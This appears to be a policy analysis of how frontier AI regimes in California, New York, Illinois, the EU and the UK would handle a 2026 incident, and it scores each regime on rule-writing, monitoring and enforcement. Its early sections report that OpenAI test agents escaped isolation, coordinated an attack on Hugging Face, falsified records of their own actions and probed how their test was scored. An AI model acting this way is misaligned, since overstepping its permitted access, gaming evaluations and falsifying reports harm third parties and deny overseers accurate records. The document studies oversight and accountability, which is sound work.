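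Whether OpenAI should have known sooner is in dispute. The California Attorney General alleges in a complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Mission Local reported that the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but added that no company working in secret would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

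The next table applies each regime to the break-in. An asterisk marks an answer that is inferred from the legal text and that no authority or court has confirmed.

| Regime | Rule for a model in testing | Was a report due? | Who could investigate | Who could punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments alone | OpenAI's own framework | No | Anyone OpenAI invited | Nobody |
| California SB 53 | OpenAI's framework, which must cover internal use | No, according to Cal OES | Attorney general | Attorney general, through a court, if OpenAI broke its framework* |
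| New York and Illinois laws, had they been in force | As in California* | Probably not* | Attorney general; in Illinois, also a yearly auditor from 2028* | Attorney general, through a court* |
| EU AI Act and code | Article 55 and the code, probably* | Probably, to the AI Office* | Commission, from 2 August | Commission, probably only for conduct from 2 August* |
| United Kingdom | None | No | AISI, if OpenAI agreed | Nobody |

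### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

The most detailed outside account of the agents' behaviour came from an investigation that no law required. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, work at its offices for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

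METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had indicated that the agents wanted the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Agents had also worked out how to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

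OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, although METR wrote that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted in the report.

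METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the researchers did a good job but barely discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. To understand those failures, a regulator would want to know who saw the first alerts, what they did, and why the tests carried on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* promised tighter network controls, more monitoring and a centralised incident response process, but METR did not check the report's claims. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes, which it says could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

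### Why SB 53 required no report

SB 53 covered OpenAI's unreleased model, assuming the company used more than 10^26 FLOP to train it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by the amount of compute used to train it, so a model can qualify before it is released.

Even so, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but less certain conclusion in July. Three of the four types of critical safety incident require a kind of harm that nobody suffered, so only the fourth, a model's deception of its developer, could have applied.

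The evidence of deception is stronger now than when Arnold and Llerena wrote that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, 16 days after Snow's testimony, METR published its evidence of falsified records. But the agents were trying to fool the program that scored their test, and a court might not consider that program part of the "controls or monitoring" that the deception must get around.

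SB 53's exception for tests probably doesn't apply. It covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED described the exception too broadly when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest condition to meet. The agents' conduct fits, since the statute lists autonomous cyberattacks among the causes of catastrophe, but the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena considered a break-in with limited costs too remote from a disaster of that size. But 700 agents cooperated on an attack that their developer failed to notice, which is about as clear a warning as anyone could expect before a disaster.

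Cal OES later defended its position by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for incidents such as the theft of a developer's payroll, but it doesn't explain why the state should not be told about a break-in by the developer's own AI.

If the break-in had been reportable, the 15-day reporting period would have ended by 5 August, counting from OpenAI's announcement. The state would have learned little new, because a report needs only a short description and OpenAI had already published one. A duty to report would matter much more for a company that prefers not to disclose incidents.

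SB 53 could still apply in another way, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the statute whether or not a reportable incident follows. If OpenAI's framework promised monitoring that the company did not carry out, the attorney general could seek a penalty. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico for the view that the break-in fell outside the existing rules on enforcement as well as disclosure, but this possibility makes that view too sweeping. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

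The New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, so they would have left the same doubt about whether the break-in qualified, but would have given OpenAI 72 hours to resolve it instead of 15 days. New York's DFS office may consider new reporting requirements. In Illinois, an auditor would eventually check whether OpenAI had followed its framework, which is close to the question OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation.

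### California's suit

California sued under older laws that cover every business. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while assuring the public that it tested them in secure environments under constant oversight. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

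Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted the customers OpenAI misled. The order to change its practices would probably still matter more to the company.

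The other claim, public nuisance, concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The traditional example is a factory whose fumes drift over a town. California is arguing, in effect, that OpenAI's tests let something harmful reach the internet. The argument is new for AI, but it has the advantage of not depending on whether OpenAI had released the model, how much computing power it took to train, or whether anybody had died.

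The complaint's caption cites these two laws but not SB 53. That alone does not rule out a claim based on SB 53, because the state can prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law by showing a breach of another statute. SB 53 also leaves remedies under other laws intact. In the complaint's introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies". This resembles the SB 53 offence of breaking one's own framework, though the introduction does not use the statute's term.

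If the state argues that those policies include OpenAI's framework, it would be using the older law to seek a court order for a violation of SB 53, whose penalty section doesn't provide for one. If it relies only on misleading statements and nuisance, California will have brought a major case about a frontier model without using its frontier AI law.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar incidents within days of the break-in, but their failures would not excuse OpenAI if it had misled its own customers.

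Pusateri also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. But according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. A court can now decide what the company must hand over.

### Other American authorities

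States without a frontier AI law also began questioning OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced the demand by 15 states on 3 August, a week before Cal OES explained its position. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

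The Federal Trade Commission has no frontier AI statute to enforce either. Its 2026 inquiries into AI developers use its general powers over deceptive and unfair practices so, much as in California's suit, the question is whether a company's conduct matched what it told its customers. The agency does not have to show that a catastrophe nearly happened.

Criminal law is a poorer fit. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. But that law applies only to intentional access, and OpenAI's staff had not meant their agents to attack anyone. Prosecutors would have to treat the agents' intentions as the company's, which would be a big leap.

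### The EU's question about unreleased models

In the EU, OpenAI's duties applied in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post and called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to a Chinese business news report (高, 2026).

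OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, though it may not have been required to. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released.

There are two good replies to this. First, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and was already public, though OpenAI could answer that it did not sell the version without safety filters. Second, Article 55 also requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development, and OpenAI has signed the code, which covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it. OpenAI therefore probably had to file a report. If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, the 

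deadline was 26 July at the latest, five days after OpenAI's announcement.

The Commission seems unlikely to fine OpenAI for the break-in itself, because it did not have the power to do so when the break-in happened. It could still investigate whether OpenAI's security and monitoring have been adequate since 2 August, and OpenAI would need to explain why it has lost control of its agents dozens of times.

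The Commission has used the incidents to issue warnings. On 7 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German website that its agents had turned into a message board, although according to other coverage OpenAI did not report that case. He would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay, as the Act requires. He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about remedies.

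Four days later he said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised recalls in connection with particular incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, though OpenAI's duties may depend on that. A recall would not affect a model that OpenAI uses only on its own servers in the United States.

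### The UK

In Britain, AISI could study the summer's incidents and test a later OpenAI model for similar behaviour, as it did with Astra. But OpenAI had no duty to report the incidents to AISI, and AISI could not have demanded the transcripts that METR saw. In October the government promised to consider how organisations should report near misses, which would address the lack of a reporting duty if it leads to one.

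### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

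The proposed definition fits the Hugging Face break-in very well, and it would cover an attack that could have exposed confidential data even if none was exposed. It fits some other incidents badly. The German website was dormant and public, so the agents that took it over may not have compromised anything confidential. Many of the 80 losses of control might fall outside the definition for similar reasons, although they are the sort of early warning a state would want.

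No amendment seems to have followed. Legislators had little time, since California's deadline for passing bills that year was 31 August. Governor Newsom's office said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but also defended the law as it stood.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He may be right, but nobody can test the claim. The bill's yearly outside audits might have exposed weak monitoring before July if the auditors had looked at how OpenAI ran its internal tests.

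### What the case shows about each job

The legislators anticipated danger from unreleased models, since SB 53 makes developers plan for it, but they were less successful at deciding when such a danger becomes an incident. Arnold and Llerena propose making reports depend on whether an event would change the government's understanding of the risks, for instance because it was unexpected or revealed a safety failure. Their test would clearly cover the break-in, but it would require more judgement than counting deaths, so an agency would have to write detailed rules for it.

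**Monitoring.** Hugging Face detected the attack, and the developer had the records that explained it. Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who can recognise and stop an intrusion. The owner of a neglected website is much less likely to notice one, as the German case suggests.

**Enforcement.** American authorities could do more under general laws than under the specialised one. They could demand answers within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, but the first lawsuit took almost four months and a judgment may take years. In the meantime, OpenAI paused some training, began to rewrite its framework and released a more capable model. Any court order will probably apply to test systems quite different from those that failed in July.

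One case cannot show how often such incidents happen. This one also reveals little about what companies do when no outsider notices, because OpenAI disclosed it after Hugging Face had already announced the attack. It is not an equal test of the regimes either, because the EU's enforcement powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI's announcement and the New York and Illinois laws were still months from taking effect. A similar break-in in 2027 would be a fairer test of all three.

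## Where each regime lies between self-regulation and regulation

No regime for frontier AI gives the state all three jobs of writing, monitoring and enforcing safety rules, and only the voluntary period left all three to developers. The other regimes divide the jobs, and the party that does a job doesn't always have final authority over it. Developers in California, for example, write their own incident reports but must by law submit them.

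| Regime | Rule-writing | Monitoring | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary period | Work: developers. Final say: developers | Work: developers and testers they invite. Final say: developers | Work: journalists, staff and customers. Final say: developers |
| EU AI Act and code | Work: legislators (duties), independent experts (code), developers (risk tiers). Final say: developers on acceptable risk, unless the AI Office successfully challenges them | Work: developers and outside evaluators. Final say: AI Office, which can demand documents and models | Work: Commission. Final say: Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
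| California SB 53 | Work: legislature (topics and reporting duties), developers (content of the framework). Final say: developers on acceptable risk | Work: developers. Final say: legislature on which reports are due, developers on most of their content | Work: attorney general. Final say: a court |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but DFS can add rules on reporting | As in California, but DFS can ask for more | Work: attorney general; DFS for disclosure statements. Final say: a court on safety breaches |
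| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Work: developers and, from 2028, an auditor. Final say: the auditor on its findings, the developer on who audits | Work: attorney general; emergency agency for disclosure statements. Final say: a court on safety breaches |
| United Kingdom | Work: developers. Final say: developers | Work: developers and AISI. Final say: developers on access, AISI on its tests and what it publishes | Work: as in the voluntary period. Final say: developers |

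### What to call each regime

The voluntary period was self-regulation, because nobody outside a company could change what its safety framework required. Governments did ask companies for the promises, and for about 15 months an executive order required American developers to report on their largest training runs. The frameworks differed a lot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some provide for deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others go no further than pausing development.

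Britain adds state testing to the same self-regulation. This falls short of co-regulation, which requires a legal mandate that AISI lacks. Ministers created the institute without legislation, and its remit shifted twice in its first 15 months (Rost 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). A government that lost interest could also close it without legislation.

California's SB 53 is harder to classify. It looks like enforced self-regulation, but the state does not approve each company's rules, so it might be only a mandatory disclosure law.

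SB 53 is more than a disclosure law, as the earlier example of two approvals for every copy of the model weights shows. A developer that used only one approval and honestly reported it would satisfy a pure disclosure law, but under SB 53 it would still have broken its own framework. It could avoid the breach by rewriting the framework first, so SB 53 works much like a disclosure law for any promise that a company is willing to rewrite in time.

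SB 53 is best described as "meta-regulation", because the state requires the company to have rules and holds it to them. It is a weak form, because meta-regulation also involves the state checking whether the company's system works. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having "no systematic way to verify compliance". California's legislators nearly fixed this. CSIS reports that they added a compulsory outside evaluator to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final text.

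Illinois requires a yearly audit, so SB 315 is the closest of the three state laws to textbook meta-regulation.

New York's law is also meta-regulation for now, but DFS could change that by using its rulemaking power. If it specified in detail what developers must report, such as how many attempts each test result took, the state would take on more of the monitoring. It would take on much less of the rule-writing, since DFS's power probably doesn't extend to deciding how much risk is acceptable. New York could end up with the state monitoring limits that companies set for themselves.

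The EU regime is co-regulation in rule-writing and direct state regulation in enforcement. The idea of a code goes back to November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models underlying AI products. Industry had less control over the resulting code than that phrase suggests. The chairs did not need consensus, and they adopted some rules that many participants had rejected. But they needed companies to sign the code, and the Commission and the member states had to find it adequate. No single party controlled all of the drafting, signing and assessment, which is roughly what "co-regulation" means.

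### Scoring the three jobs

Scores make it easier to see how much the order of the regimes depends on any one judgement. Each regime gets 0 for a job if the developer decides alone, 1 if the developer shares the decision, and 2 if an outside body has the final say. The scores are only illustrative, and they rate the law as written, including the parts of the New York and Illinois laws that have not yet taken effect.

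| Regime | Rule-writing | Monitoring | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| California SB 53 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Voluntary period | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The EU and the three states get 1 for rule-writing because legislators chose the duties while developers choose how much risk to accept. The EU gets 2 for monitoring because the AI Office can demand documents and access to the model. The states can require reports but rely on developers to fill them in. Illinois also requires an outside auditor, but the developer picks the auditor. All four get 2 for enforcement because a court or the Commission decides the case. Britain gets its only point for AISI.

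Regimes with equal scores still differ in some ways. For instance, New York requires developers to register, while California relies on its officials to work out which companies the law covers (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026).

The regimes stay in the same order however the jobs are weighted, because the EU scores at least as high as each state on every job, each state at least as high as Britain, and Britain at least as high as the voluntary period. Counting monitoring five times as much as rule-writing, for example, wouldn't change the order.

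Illinois's score of 1 for monitoring is probably the most contestable. The developer hires the auditor but cannot write the findings or tie the fee to them, so a 2 would be defensible. Illinois would then tie with the EU for the highest total, at 5 points. The rest of the order would not change.

That tie would be misleading because the auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the AI Office can test the model itself. A developer with a weak framework therefore has much less to fear from the auditor than from the AI Office.

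A reader who thinks the only rule that matters is the one that sets acceptable risk could also lower California's score for rule-writing to 0. California's total would then drop to 3, still well above Britain's. New York, Illinois and perhaps the EU would each lose a point for the same reason, and the order of the regimes would not change.

Other scorers would surely disagree on more than this. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty technical methods of governing how people use AI models on a four-point scale, and a second person rated seven of them again. The two gave the same rating to five of the seven. At that rate, a second scorer would change about five of the eighteen scores here, though the three-point scale used here leaves less room to disagree.

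The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 is a better example of how two regimes can have the same total score but differ in kind. It would have scored 2 for rule-writing, because a court would ultimately have decided whether a risk was unreasonable. It would also have scored 1 for monitoring and 2 for enforcement, for a total of 5, the same as the EU. A New York court could have ruled that a developer's danger threshold was far too high, but the state would have had no power to demand the model and test it. The EU's AI Office has that power, but it starts from a threshold that the developer chose.

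Whether the New York bill or the EU scores higher depends on the weights. The bill gets 7 and the EU 6 if rule-writing counts double, and the scores swap if monitoring counts double instead.

### Why published classifications disagree

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as turning a patchwork of self-regulation into a statutory system with duties and penalties. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "disclosure-centered" and finds that it matches ten principles of AI governance only partly or vaguely. Both descriptions are accurate. Brookings stresses the new penalties, while Stanford stresses what companies must do, which is mostly to publish information.

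Others agree on what SB 53 does but disagree on whether that is good. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes it as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Reason Foundation approves of the law because it is narrow (*California's AI law works by staying narrow*). Americans for Responsible Innovation considers it too weak to serve as a national standard, and quotes Governor Newsom, who signed it, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

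The GW Regulatory Studies Center treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as one regime that is drawing closer to the EU's. It expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If they do, the three laws together would get the highest score that any of them gets on each job. Their total would still be 4 using the table's scores, or 5 using the more generous score for Illinois's auditors.

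The Center compares the EU AI Act with American product-safety law, under which a product must meet safety requirements before it goes on sale. None of the three state laws sets such requirements for a model. The comparison fits the draft federal bill that the Center also discusses better, though the Center concedes that general-purpose AI does not fit the category of a product. CSIS's description of the state laws as "light-touch" seems more accurate.

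Sources disagree more fundamentally about the EU. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the AI Act's implementation as combining industry-led self-regulation with public enforcement. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, written about the code's second draft, instead emphasises how much discretion the law's ambiguities give the AI Office.

Part of the difference is scope. *Regulating AI Agents* covers the whole Act, including the technical standards for high-risk systems, which are drafted by committees whose members come largely from industry. "Industry-led" describes those committees much better than it describes a code that independent experts wrote. The rest of the difference depends on which step in the process a paper emphasizes. The developer first chooses safeguards it considers "appropriate", which looks like self-regulation. The AI Office then makes the final decision to accept or reject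 that choice, which looks like state regulation.

The label given to a regime can also affect how people judge it. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts over several rounds on the future of European AI policy. It asked them whether the EU should keep relying on "industry self-regulation" through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. They strongly disagreed, and one wrote that competition makes self-regulation "wholly unsuitable". The experts might have judged the same arrangements less harshly if the question had called them "co-regulation".

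Where a regime falls also depends on how regulation is defined. Levi-Faur (2010), in *Regulation & Regulatory Governance*, includes rules that companies and social groups make for others, but excludes rules that a legislature formulates directly. Under this definition, neither SB 53's ten topics nor a developer's policy for itself would be regulation, but a reporting rule from DFS would be. Most people would find it odd to exclude the statute, but the definition draws attention to who fills in the details, which in California is the developer.

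### Powers on paper and powers in use

If the enforcement column counted only penalties and orders already imposed under a frontier AI law, every regime would apparently score 0 in early December 2026. The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites only older laws, the Commission has sent questions and issued warnings, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. The EU's total would drop to 3 points and California's to 2, not far above Britain's 1.

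In practice, Britain may be ahead of the EU in monitoring. AISI has tested both Astra models and published results. The AI Office can demand access to any frontier model on the European market, but there seems to be no public record that it has done so. But AISI lost early access in September, which shows how easily Britain's lead could disappear.

Rost's ratings show a similar reversal. Rost rated six arrangements as failing, strained, adequate or strong on six criteria from political theory. Two of the criteria, accountability and corrigibility, are close to monitoring and enforcement. Accountability covers whether outsiders can see what happens, demand reasons and impose consequences. Corrigibility here means whether anyone outside can correct or stop the system.

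| | Accountability | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate |
| AISI | Adequate | Failing |
| Voluntary commitments | Failing | Strained |

AISI comes first on accountability and last on corrigibility, so no single order fits both columns.

These ratings need some care because Rost was the only rater and published in April 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules for frontier models. The EU's low mark for accountability is also partly based on member states' delays in appointing national authorities. Those authorities matter for high-risk systems but much less for frontier models, which the Commission supervises itself. It is also strange that AISI does worse on corrigibility than the voluntary commitments, since Britain's creation of a testing institute did not make developers any less able to fix their own models. Rost gave the companies credit for that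 ability and AISI none, but accepts that a reviewer could reasonably mark the companies as failing too.

AISI can find out a good deal about a model but has no power to stop it. The EU has more power to stop a model, but in April it had hardly begun examining models.

### Does a single line mislead?

Critics of a line from self-regulation to state regulation have several good arguments. One is that very different regimes can get the same total. If writing, monitoring and enforcing the rules are each scored 0, 1 or 2, there are 27 combinations but only seven totals, from 0 to 6. Seven of the combinations add up to 3. In one, the state writes the rules, shares the monitoring with the company and leaves enforcement to the company. In another, the company writes the rules, shares the monitoring with the state and faces state penalties.

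The line also runs only from the developer to the state, so it has no obvious place for anyone else. In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the attack and METR, a private organisation, examined the agents' records. Both did work that a regulator might have done. *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017) uses the term "regulatory pluralism" for approaches that harness businesses and third parties as well as governments. Steurer objects that scholars often group companies and campaign groups together as "private actors", although they want different things. The scores above have a similar fault, since "outside body" covers both a public regulator and an auditor who depends on developers' fees.

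A regime's score depends on who writes, monitors and enforces its rules, so it is a poor guide to how strict those rules are. A regime would score 6 if a state agency wrote, monitored and enforced a single rule requiring every developer to publish a telephone number, though that rule would protect almost nobody. A company's own framework would score 0 even if it were demanding.

A regime can score low on rule-writing by choice. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that developers know best how to make their models safe, so regulators should set principles and let developers work out the practices, under close oversight. More specific rules might become preferable once adequate safety measures exist and outsiders can devise them about as well as developers. On this view, a 1 for rule-writing is sensible for now, but only with strong monitoring, which California lacks and the EU has on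 paper.

Defenders of the line can reply that it still shows which job would have to move to a different body to change a regime's character. The table applies this idea to changes discussed in earlier sections.

| Regime | Possible change | Score that would move | What the regime would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | An agency must approve each framework | Rule-writing, from 1 to 2 | Enforced self-regulation, much like the coal-mine rules of 1982 |
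| New York | DFS decides in detail what developers must report | Monitoring, from 1 to 2 | State monitoring of company-written limits |
| Illinois | The state chooses the auditor | Monitoring, from 1 to 2 | Meta-regulation with independent checking |
| EU | A European standard sets common risk tiers | Rule-writing, from 1 to 2 | State enforcement of common limits |
| United Kingdom | A regulator can penalise developers | Enforcement, from 0 to 2, and rule-writing, from 0 to at least 1 | Depends on who writes the rules |

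The reply works very well for California. Its scores differ from those of the coal-mine regime only in rule-writing, so a legislator who wanted true enforced self-regulation would know that the missing element is in rule-writing and that larger fines wouldn't supply it.

Britain is a harder case, because responsibility for writing the rules and for enforcing them would have to change hands together. A regulator needs rules to enforce, and no British law sets out what a frontier developer must do. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) proposes an independent regulator for frontier companies, with obligations in line with the Seoul commitments and the EU's rules. AISI would remain inside government as a separate source of expertise, so monitoring might stay largely where it is.

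The reply succeeds because of the three separate scores. The total adds nothing to it, and a legislator who knew only that California had 4 points would not know what to change. Keeping the jobs separate can make a comparison harder to follow, though. Steurer notes that Levi-Faur's sorting of regimes by who sets, monitors and enforces the rules can produce up to 36 types, which makes the basic ones hard to see. This is a minor problem with only six regimes to compare.
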